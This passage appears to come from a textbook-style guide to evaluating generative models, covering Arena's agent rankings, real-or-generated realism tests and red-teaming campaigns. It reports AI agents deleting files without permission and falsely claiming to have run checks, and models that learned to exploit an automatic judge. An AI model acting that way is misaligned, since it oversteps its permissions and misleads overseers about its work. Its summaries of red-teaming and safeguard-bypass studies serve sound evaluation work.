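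Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. That isn't evidence of biased rankings, and outsiders can use its public ranking code and vote samples to check part of the calculation, but not all of it, because Arena doesn't release full conversation logs. In private evaluations, though, it shares conversations with developers after removing personal details. Paying customers may thus learn more than others about what Arena's voters ask for and like, which is close to the inequality that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized.

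### Ranking agents by what happens

Voting between two answers works for a short reply or a picture, but less well for an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing a program. Few people would watch two agents work for an hour and then choose between them. In June 2026, Arena (2026) launched Agent Arena, which ranks models without pairwise votes.

Each user works with one agent, and Arena chooses the model behind it at random. Software then extracts several signals from the session. At launch there were five: whether the user marked the task as a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average for a model picked at random:

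$$\tau_k=E[Y\mid\text{model }k]-E[Y\mid\text{random model}]$$

Users get models at random, so a model can't score well just because its users bring easier tasks. The scale is also large, with 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch.

Arena has had to fix two of its signals. The original correction score counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake. An agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 when told would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, although most people would prefer the second. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because which sessions contain mistakes depends on the model. At the end of September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge, so that getting things right the first time counts. Two weeks later it replaced the command-recovery score, which had a similar fault because a model that never failed earned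 no credit. Many models changed position as a result.

Arena has also begun to measure behaviour that users might not notice. Its Alignment Index, from October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions on failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is complete. Newer models generally did better, but even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks. A user who believed such a claim would probably have marked the task as a success.

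## Testing whether people can tell generated from real

People can like an output without believing it is real. The listeners who preferred Suno's clips to human recordings were choosing the music they enjoyed more, and some of them may well have guessed that a computer made it. A Turing-style test measures only realism when it uses pictures, sound or video, while a test that uses conversation measures how well a machine imitates a person.

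### How to set up the test

| Design | What the judge does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | Looks at one item and answers "real" or "generated" | The score depends partly on how suspicious the judge is |
| Forced choice | Looks at a real and a generated item together and picks the real one | Every generated item needs a suitable real partner |
| Timed exposure | Sees one item for a fraction of a second, then answers | It tests only a first glance |
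| Two-party conversation | Chats with one partner, who may be a person or a machine | The judge has no person to compare the machine with |
| Three-party conversation | Chats with a person and a machine at once and picks the person | Each result takes the time of two people |

Whatever the test's design, the real and generated items should differ only in where they came from. If the real photographs are wide and the generated images are square, judges can get every answer right from the shape alone. Evaluators therefore match size, resolution and subject, and in conversations they delay the machine's replies so that their speed doesn't give it away. They should also tell judges what share of the items is real. Otherwise some will assume that nearly everything is fake and answer accordingly.

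### HYPE and the effect of truncation

*HYPE*, which Stanford researchers built in 2019 as the first standardised test for images, has a timed and an untimed form.

In the timed form, a picture appears for half a second, followed by four scrambled images that wipe out any after-image. The judge answers "real" or "fake" and learns at once whether that was right. After a right answer the next picture appears for less time, and after a wrong one for more, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The aim is to find the exposure at which the judge is right 75% of the time. If a right answer takes *a* milliseconds off the exposure and a wrong one adds *b*, the exposure stops drifting at an accuracy of *p* where

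$$p\,a=(1-p)\,b$$

For *p* to be 0.75, *b* must be three times *a*. (The paper gives the steps as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, which would settle at 25%, so the two figures are probably swapped.) Each judge does three rounds of 150 pictures. A model's score is the most frequent exposure time in each round, averaged over rounds and judges.

In the untimed form, each judge looks at 50 real and 50 generated pictures for as long as they like, and the score is the share they get wrong. The researchers recommend 30 judges per model. To qualify, judges had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real pictures and 65% of the generated ones in an entrance test. They earned two cents for each correct answer in the main task. Testing one model cost about $60, compared with $360 for the timed form.

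The table gives the untimed results for faces, along with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an automatic score where lower is better. The researchers used two collections of face photographs, CelebA at 64×64 pixels and FFHQ at 1,024×1,024.

| Faces and model | Generated taken for real | Real taken for generated | Overall error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, StyleGAN with truncation | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | 131.7 |
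| CelebA, ProGAN | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| CelebA, BEGAN | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| CelebA, WGAN-GP | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 43.6 |
| FFHQ, StyleGAN with truncation | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| FFHQ, StyleGAN without truncation | 18.5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 4.4 |

The last two rows both come from StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a face, sampled with and without truncation. Truncation moves each list part of the way towards the average list (30% here), so unusual faces become rare. Judges made more mistakes on the truncated faces (27.6% instead of 19.0%), but the FID more than tripled.

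Both measures worked correctly, since lost variety raises the FID but can't lower a score for single faces. The more typical faces that remain probably also have fewer visible flaws. Truncation doesn't always help, though, and the researchers found no detectable difference when they applied it to BigGAN, which generates images of objects and animals.

Across the six rows, the human scores and FID were almost uncorrelated (−0.03, where −1 would be perfect agreement). Six models are too few to say much about FID in general. The StyleGAN pair is better evidence because only the sampling changed between the two.

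With no time limit, judges did no better than guessing on StyleGAN's small faces, yet in the timed form another group supposedly reached 75% accuracy on the same model after seeing each face for an average of 439 milliseconds. Feedback is the most likely explanation. The timed judges learned after each of 450 pictures whether they had been right, and Salimans and colleagues had already found that such feedback teaches people to spot flaws. The timed form also failed to separate BEGAN from WGAN-GP because both hit its floor of 100 milliseconds, although the untimed form separated them clearly.

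### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

Judges took 62.2% of StyleGAN's small faces for real, and 60.7% of the real photographs. They tended to answer "real" whichever kind of image they saw, and the 62.2% mostly reflects that tendency.

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer. It assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of artificiality, which is stronger on average for generated items. The impressions from real and generated items form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the point at which the judge starts to answer "generated", measured from halfway between the peaks.

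Let *H* be the share of generated items that judges call generated, and *F* the share of real items that they call generated. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve (0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%). A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the items apart. A positive *c* means that the judge is reluctant to say "generated".

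A study from January 2026 makes a good example. Runway's *The Turing Reel* describes a test of Gen-4.5, the company's own video generator. Each of 1,043 people judged 20 five-second clips, half of them real. To make the generated clips, the company took the first frame of a real clip and let the model continue from there. It generated each clip once, without choosing the best of several attempts. Viewers were right about 58.0% of the real clips and 56.1% of the generated ones. *H* is therefore 0.561 and *F* is 0.420, which gives

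$$d'=0.154+0.202=0.36,\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.154-0.202)=0.02$$

These viewers had a little sensitivity and almost no bias. The same theory predicts that they would have been right about 60% of the time, instead of 57%, if they had watched a real and a generated clip side by side, because a second clip would have given them more information. Error rates from one-at-a-time and forced-choice tests are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same people and clips.

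Runway announced that over 90% of participants could not reliably distinguish its videos from real ones. It counted someone as able to do so if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, and 99 people did. The chance of reaching 15 by tossing a coin is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 2.07\%$$

so about 22 of the 1,043 would have got there by luck. The excess shows that people had some real ability.

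The 90% figure is still misleading, because twenty clips are too few to classify a person. The company would count about three quarters of people who are right 65% of the time in the long run as unable to tell, because they would get fewer than 15 right. The 99 who reached 15 don't look like a gifted minority either. If every viewer had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 83 would have reached 15. The average accuracy is a better summary, and with nearly 21,000 answers it is clearly above 50%.

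The company also had a commercial interest in a result near 50%, and it chose the source clips. Its results by subject are still useful to a buyer. Accuracy was between 58% and 65% on clips of people, but only 45% to 47% on animals and architecture. An advertiser who needs talking faces would take a bigger risk than one who needs street scenes.

### Conversations with a person and a machine

Turing's version of the test lets the judge ask questions and follow up on anything that seems odd. Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) ran it with modern language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The judge sees a person and a machine on a split screen, knows that exactly one of them is human, and can compare their answers. Earlier studies had mostly used the simpler two-party version, in which the judge can call every partner human.

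The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people on Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the witness trying to be recognised as human. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 of them.

Some models received a basic prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine. A machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator took it for the human.

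| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With the basic prompt, the model did not do significantly better than a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona's effect doesn't undermine the pass, because every machine needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That seems right, but it means the result applies to the model and its prompt together.

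Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitator, so the researchers ran another study on Prolific with 15-minute conversations. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its rounds and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages, but participants still could not reliably detect either language model.

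Interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of rounds) or asked about opinions and feelings (50%), and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something strange or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, although few did so. Interrogators who knew more about language models were not reliably more accurate.

If interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would pick it about 50% of the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were clearly noticing a difference and misreading it. Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can match the interrogator's idea of a person better than an actual stranger does. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. If interrogators learn that machines often use chatty slang to pass as human, the same transcripts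 could produce a very different score.

### What a result near 50% can hide

If a machine passes whenever people do no better than chance, a bad experiment can produce a pass. Judges who click at random give the machine a 50% win rate, and so do judges who can't see the pictures properly. ELIZA served as a check for this problem. Interrogators identified it 77% of the time in the five-minute studies and 83% in the longer one, so the method worked at least for a machine that was easy to detect. Not all of ELIZA's wins came from carelessness, as one interrogator chose it because "I don't think AI would be so rude". Careless guessing can move a win rate towards 50% but can't raise it to GPT-4.5's 73%, so the check matters more for LLaMa's 56%.

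An evaluator of images can check the judges by mixing in pictures from an old or deliberately weakened model. If they can't pick those out either, the new model's 50% score isn't evidence that its pictures are realistic.

Small samples also make passing easier. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of 76 rounds. That is 42%, but with so few rounds it was not significantly below 50%, so it counted as indistinguishable in that group. An evaluator who wants to claim that people can't tell should decide beforehand how close to 50% is close enough and show that the true rate lies inside that range. If the range is 45% to 55% and the true rate is exactly 50%, a 90% chance of confirming it takes about

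$$\frac{(1.645+1.645)^2}{4\times 0.05^2}\approx 1{,}080$$

independent verdicts.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had far fewer when they repeated the three-party test in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail, because models train on relatively little Finnish and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They used ChatGPT 5.2 as the imitator and asked it to write its own persona prompt, so that their skill at writing prompts would not affect the result. In each game, a judge sent questions to a person and the machine, saw both answers together and explained each guess. Games took 30 to 100 minutes.

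Judges were right in 17 of 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which met the researchers' preregistered criterion for a pass. But with only 33 decided verdicts, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the results are also consistent with judges being able to identify the person two times in three. The paper doesn't describe including a weak program such as ELIZA to check that judges could detect an obvious machine.

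The judges' explanations are more informative than the overall score. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the rest. Judges who probed for known limits of language models were right more often than wrong. An overall score near 50% can therefore combine useful clues with clues that judges take as evidence for the wrong answer. This machine's prompt called for everyday expressions, and it overdid the casual style. A judge who knew that could have used the colloquial Finnish to identify it. Segersven and Henttonen treat the outcome as depending on what the judges believe about AI as well as on the model.

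### Why one study finds 54% and another 85%

Published accuracy figures for pictures of people vary widely. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports 54% accuracy among 165 people, barely above guessing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report 85% accuracy among 1,664 people. Both studies showed 20 pictures one at a time and used generators from 2025.

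The studies chose their pictures differently. For each real photograph, Pavão gave its caption to Midjourney, an image generator, several times and picked the most realistic result by hand. He acknowledges that this biases the sample, but argues that people who post generated pictures also choose their best ones. His method is reasonable for testing whether a determined person can fool the public, but poor for measuring how realistic a typical Midjourney picture looks. Even within this difficult set, accuracy ranged from 26% on one image to 87% on another, so a different selection could have produced a very different overall accuracy.

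Kim and Kim asked ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 to recreate photographs from the FFHQ collection. About 69% of participants said they judged by a painting-like appearance, so many of the generated images apparently had a telltale look. Participants also got feedback on four practice pictures before the scoring began, which may have taught them to recognize that look.

The table compares the results with two from earlier in this section. The values of d′ and *c* are calculated from each study's average accuracy.

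| Material | Right on real | Right on generated | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked Midjourney pictures of people | 55.8% | 51.8% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gen-4.5 video clips | 58.0% | 56.1% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| StyleGAN faces from 2019, with truncation | 73.2% | 71.6% | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits from 2025 | 85.7% | 84.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |

In the bottom two rows, generated portraits were easier to detect in 2025 than in 2019, although both studies took their real photographs from the same collection. The redrawn look, the practice and the judges are more likely reasons for this than changes in the technology. Evaluators should compare models only within one study, where the same kind of judges see all of them under the same conditions.

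Accuracy depends heavily on who is judging. In the portrait study, it fell from 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among people in their sixties, and the decline was steeper on phones than on computers. Pavão's participants took 7 seconds per picture on average, and their slower answers were more accurate. The participants in both studies were volunteers who found the test online, so neither study's average accuracy describes the general public.

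Training can raise accuracy, but it sometimes only makes people more suspicious. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real ones by 5. In their own study, they gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on flaws such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 different ones after it, and half the group saw the two sets in the opposite order.

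Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, from 72% to 81%, with a 95% interval for the gain of about 3 to 15 points. Most of the gain came from real pictures, where accuracy rose by 14 points, so the analysts had not simply become more likely to call pictures fake. The design can't fully separate the effect of the lesson from that of practice, because everyone had already judged 40 pictures by the second round. A picture editor who has had half an hour of instruction is still likely to make fewer errors than the untrained customers on whom a company tests its pictures of houses.

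### Machine judges on the same portraits

Since July 2026, the best vision–language models have also outperformed young adults at this task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 general-purpose models 198 of the portraits that people had judged. The best of the 14 models tested in June only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Of the five newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

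Claude Fable 5's results show why sensitivity and bias need separate figures. It caught all 132 generated portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs generated. Its d′ of 3.41 was the highest in the study, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties. Yet its single-run score of 88.6% was no better than theirs, because its criterion was too biased toward answering "generated" (*c* = −0.97), while people of every age had criteria near zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had an even stronger bias. It caught 96% of the generated portraits but was right about only 32% of the real ones, so reporting only the first figure would have made a poor detector look excellent.

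If people score 50% when telling generated pictures from real ones, the pictures may still differ in ways that automatic detectors can find. A stock-photo company concerned with what its customers notice can rely on human judges, but if its clients run detectors on everything they buy, it needs to test with detectors too.

### The cost of a forced-choice study

Real-or-generated tests are cheap when a judge can answer at a glance. The untimed *HYPE* test cost $60 for 3,000 answers in 2019, or two cents each. Testing text costs more because judges have to read it.

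In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a particular person's next message, either in a chat with an AI assistant or on Reddit. In the human test, judges read some of the person's earlier messages and then chose which of two replies that person had really written. Each choice came with an average of 1,300 words to read for chat and nearly 1,700 for Reddit. The researchers asked judges questions about the messages to check that they had read them, and dropped anyone who got fewer than 75% right.

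The study used verdicts from 360 people on Prolific, who each judged ten pairs for $6. With fees and taxes, it cost about $2,880, or 80 cents a verdict. It covered three models in two settings, so each combination had 600 verdicts and cost about $480. Each win rate had a margin of error of roughly 5 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many verdicts and cost about $1,900 per combination.

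Human judges picked the best model's reply over the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit. Wang and colleagues are cautious about the Reddit figure because people found that material harder to judge. In most conditions, an automatic judge picked the real reply more accurately than a majority of the human judges, which suggests the replies still contained clues most people missed.

### After a model passes

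A model that passes has produced output that seemed realistic or humanlike to one group of judges under one set of conditions. Its output may still lack variety, as the truncated faces did, or ignore half of every prompt. The model could even pass by reproducing memorised photographs, because judges can't recognise a copy of a picture they have never seen.

Passing a conversation test is not strong evidence of intelligence. Few interrogators tested reasoning, and one of the more reliable signs of a person was ignorance of something a machine would know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

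When several models score near 50%, the test can no longer rank them. An evaluator can make the test harder by giving judges feedback, money for right answers or more time, or by recruiting experts. Jones and Bergen propose conversations of an hour or more, which would be closer to the conditions of a long-running fraud. Splitting the results by what the images show often helps too, since a model with an average near 50% may still fail on hands or faces. Shortening the exposure does not help at this stage, because people who can't tell generated from real with unlimited time won't be able to in half a second.

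If customers can't tell version A's or version B's houses from photographs, the company learns more by measuring something else, such as whether each version draws the three chimneys in the prompt or how many kinds of house it produces.

Training models on a test can also make it less useful for evaluation. Wang and colleagues rewarded their models whenever an automatic judge mistook a generated reply for the real one. In early runs, the models learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real person's. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge, so they capped the reward to give little extra for seeming more human than the real person. For the evaluation, they used a different automatic judge and human judges who had played no part in the training.

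## Searching for failures on purpose

Ratings, comparisons and real-or-generated tests mostly use prompts that resemble ordinary requests. A failure that happens once in several thousand requests will probably not show up in such a study, even if it is serious enough to stop a release. In adversarial probing, evaluators search for such failures on purpose. The textbook publisher, for instance, could ask people to find any prompt that makes version B draw a demeaning picture of homes in another country.

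The organisers of a probing campaign first say which failures count and choose who will probe. They set a budget and a stopping rule, record every attempt, and have other people label the results. After the developer fixes what the campaign found, the organisers test again.

### Saying which failures count

Many researchers search for failures without first defining harm themselves. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the criteria of whatever software judged the outputs.

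Evaluators have to decide whether a failure means only that the model did what the prober asked, or that the output could also cause harm. For example, a model asked for fake news might comply with an obvious joke that would deceive nobody. Wan and colleagues counted a fake news story as a failure only if it could plausibly do harm, but for weapons and hacking they counted any answer that gave steps, even if the steps would not work. Other evaluators could reasonably use different criteria and get a different total from the same outputs.

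The organisers also have to decide how much to tell the probers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ran from one line to several hundred words. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises in 45 ways and had a language model follow them in 22,500 attempts on five other models. More attempts succeeded when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. More attempts also succeeded when the instructions included examples, and fewer succeeded when they defined the harm.

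Five originals are too few to separate the effect of an example or a definition from that of their other differences, and people may respond differently from a language model. But the differences are still a good reason to pilot the instructions and publish them with the results. The people who label the outputs need the full definition, even if the probers see little or none of it.

### Choosing who probes

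*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large campaign with crowd workers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say offensive or harmful things. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and by their account about 35% of attempts succeeded.

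Even that many attempts left gaps. The models' training data included computer code, but the researchers found no attempts to obtain harmful code. Anthropic's staff, probing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The researchers also doubted that all the workers knew enough chemistry, for example, to judge whether a dangerous answer was accurate. Experts can judge that, but they cost more and may overlook failures outside their field.

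An open call can help find skilled probers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that was open to any adult living in the US. It enrolled 457 people to probe three applications, including a meal planner that they tried to make give harmful food advice. The organisers picked the team for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers.

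The people a failure affects can sometimes recognise it more easily than others can. In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, the Singaporean agency IMDA reports that it invited experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. They found over 1,000 prompts that elicited such stereotypes across four language models. The textbook publisher could do the same on a smaller scale with a few teachers from each country its books cover.

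This work can be unpleasant. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who face prejudice from people who attended prestigious ones. The participants used their own experience of discrimination to find biased answers. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a sense of agency from protecting others. The researchers had warned applicants about offensive content and turned away seven whose answers suggested symptoms of trauma.

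### People and programs

Programs can probe a model thousands of times without getting tired or upset. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and manual probing on Crucible, a public site where people try to get past the safeguards of language models. The data cover 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts, of which 4,214 succeeded. Software confirmed each success, so raters didn't have to agree on what was harmful. When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

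Automation probably explains only part of that gap. Users chose their own method, and those who could write a program to probe a model were likely to know more about security. The researchers also initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so a user who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. A fairer comparison would assign people to a method at random and give everyone the same time. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, users who succeeded manually often did so about five times faster than those who used automation.

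Programs can also build on what people find. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts that people had written to get unsafe pictures from image models, and used language models to generate about 27,650 variants in 12 hours. Three automatic classifiers checked the resulting pictures. Two flagged a smaller share of pictures from the variants than from the human prompts (31% against 41%, and 12% against 18%), but the third flagged a larger share (36% against 15%). The variants mentioned 535 places and the human prompts 58, although a set nearly 28 times as large would be expected to mention more.

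*PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes a program that writes prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a political strategist. The personas made the prompts more successful and more varied, but the paper warns that they can be stereotypes and cannot replace real experience. The publisher could reasonably use a program to try to reproduce a known failure across 100 countries, but it would still need people who know those countries to recognise a new kind of failure.

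### Budgets, stopping rules and records

A budget should limit the number of attempts per person as well as the total for the campaign. In the Anthropic study, about 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some of them filled in the same template repeatedly because they were paid per task. One Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total.

The stopping rule depends on what the organisers want to know. If they want to find as many kinds of failure as possible, they can stop when new successes mostly repeat old ones. If they want a rate, they should fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a team stops at its first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. Over many such campaigns, the average reported rate would be

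$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}\approx 4.7\%$$

which is nearly five times the true rate, because teams that get lucky early report very high figures.

The record should include unsuccessful attempts, since nobody can calculate a success rate without them. For each attempt, it should give the exact prompt and output, the model's version and settings, and who made the attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that they often could not correct flawed comparisons afterwards because the original researchers had not kept such detail.

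### What 300 attempts without a failure show

Suppose probers make 300 independent attempts of one kind and none succeeds. If the chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. A handy approximation for any clean run of *n* attempts is 3/*n*.

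Now suppose that a failure really does occur once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 300 is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 0.26$$

so about three campaigns in four would miss it. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 attempts. If customers made 100,000 similar requests a day, they would meet the failure about 100 times a day.

The bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the probers made, so 300 attempts in English without a failure are very little evidence about Khmer. It also holds only if the attempts are independent and the labellers notice every failure. If 30 people each try ten versions of their own idea, and all ten versions succeed or fail together, the campaign has only 30 independent attempts and the bound rises to about 10%. If the labellers catch only half of the failures, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

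Rarer failures quickly take too many samples to measure this way. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, note that measuring a rate near 1 in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of samples. Their method makes a model fail more often, measures the higher rate with fewer samples, and uses it to estimate the original rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method uses the probabilities that a model gives to each word or part of a word before and after safety training. Outsiders usually can't see these probabilities for a commercial model.

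### Disagreement over what is harmful

Probers shouldn't be the final judges of their own success, especially if they earn money or points for it. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale of 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original prober was low, with a Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the prober.

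Agreement depends heavily on the type of harm. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. The 214 participants tried 12,087 different prompts, and 88 participants submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. Five professional raters checked each pair. Based on their ratings, about 70% of the submitted pictures were unsafe, but the participants and raters often disagreed about why.

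| Type of failure | Reported by participants | Chosen by at least one rater | Chosen by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

A majority rule would have removed nearly all the reports of stereotypes. Some of those reports may have been mistaken, but the raters may also not have recognised stereotypes about groups they knew little about. The competition drew on a pool of only 14 raters, who were probably much less diverse than the participants. The raters were right on 92% of the pictures with known answers that the organisers had mixed in, so they weren't careless.

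The wording of a question or prompt can also change the result. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that 637 annotators consistently judged generated pictures more harmful to others than to themselves, so "Is this harmful to you?" and "Is this harmful to others?" are different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings that differed by as much as 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording.

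The textbook publisher should therefore keep every rater's answer and send each disputed picture to people from the country it shows. If one Cambodian teacher objects to a picture and four British raters see nothing wrong, the publisher should ask more Cambodian teachers before dismissing the objection.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, that ended in a failure of the model. The choice between attempts and goals makes an enormous difference. On Crucible, 1.97% of single attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

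$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%), at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a paper claimed an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 attempts at each request and the older one got only one, so the two rates could not be used to tell which method was better.

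Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, can also create differences between equally safe models. If α is the true success rate, *s* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of unsuccessful attempts that the judge wrongly counts, the expected result is

$$s\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose half of the attempts on each of two models, A and B, really succeed. On A, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On B, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the measured success rate is 46% for A and 60% for B.

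Wan and colleagues saw this happen when they ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two versions of Llama, Meta's language model. By their own labels, attacks succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). One evaluator put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. A paper that used only one evaluator could have named either model as safer, depending on which evaluator it used.

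None of these figures is the rate at which ordinary users meet a failure. That rate depends on how often people type each prompt, *x*, as well as on how often the prompt fails:

$$r=\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the prompt's share of ordinary use and *p*(*x*) is its chance of failure. Probers look for prompts with a high *p*(*x*), however rare they are. Suppose one customer prompt in 10,000 is of a risky kind that fails 30% of the time, and the others never fail. Probers who concentrate on the risky kind will report a 30% failure rate, while the rate for customers is 0.003%, or 30 failures in a million pictures.

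An attack success rate can be lower than the failure rate in ordinary use, though. Probers looking for shocking pictures may never type "a kitchen in Ghana", which customers might type every day and which might go wrong every time. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) therefore treats red teaming and field testing, which studies people in regular use, as separate levels of evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers another way to estimate failures at scale. It measures how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the set of prompts grows, and extends the trend, for example from 1,000 prompts to 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts, so the prompts still need to resemble real use.

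### Testing again after a fix

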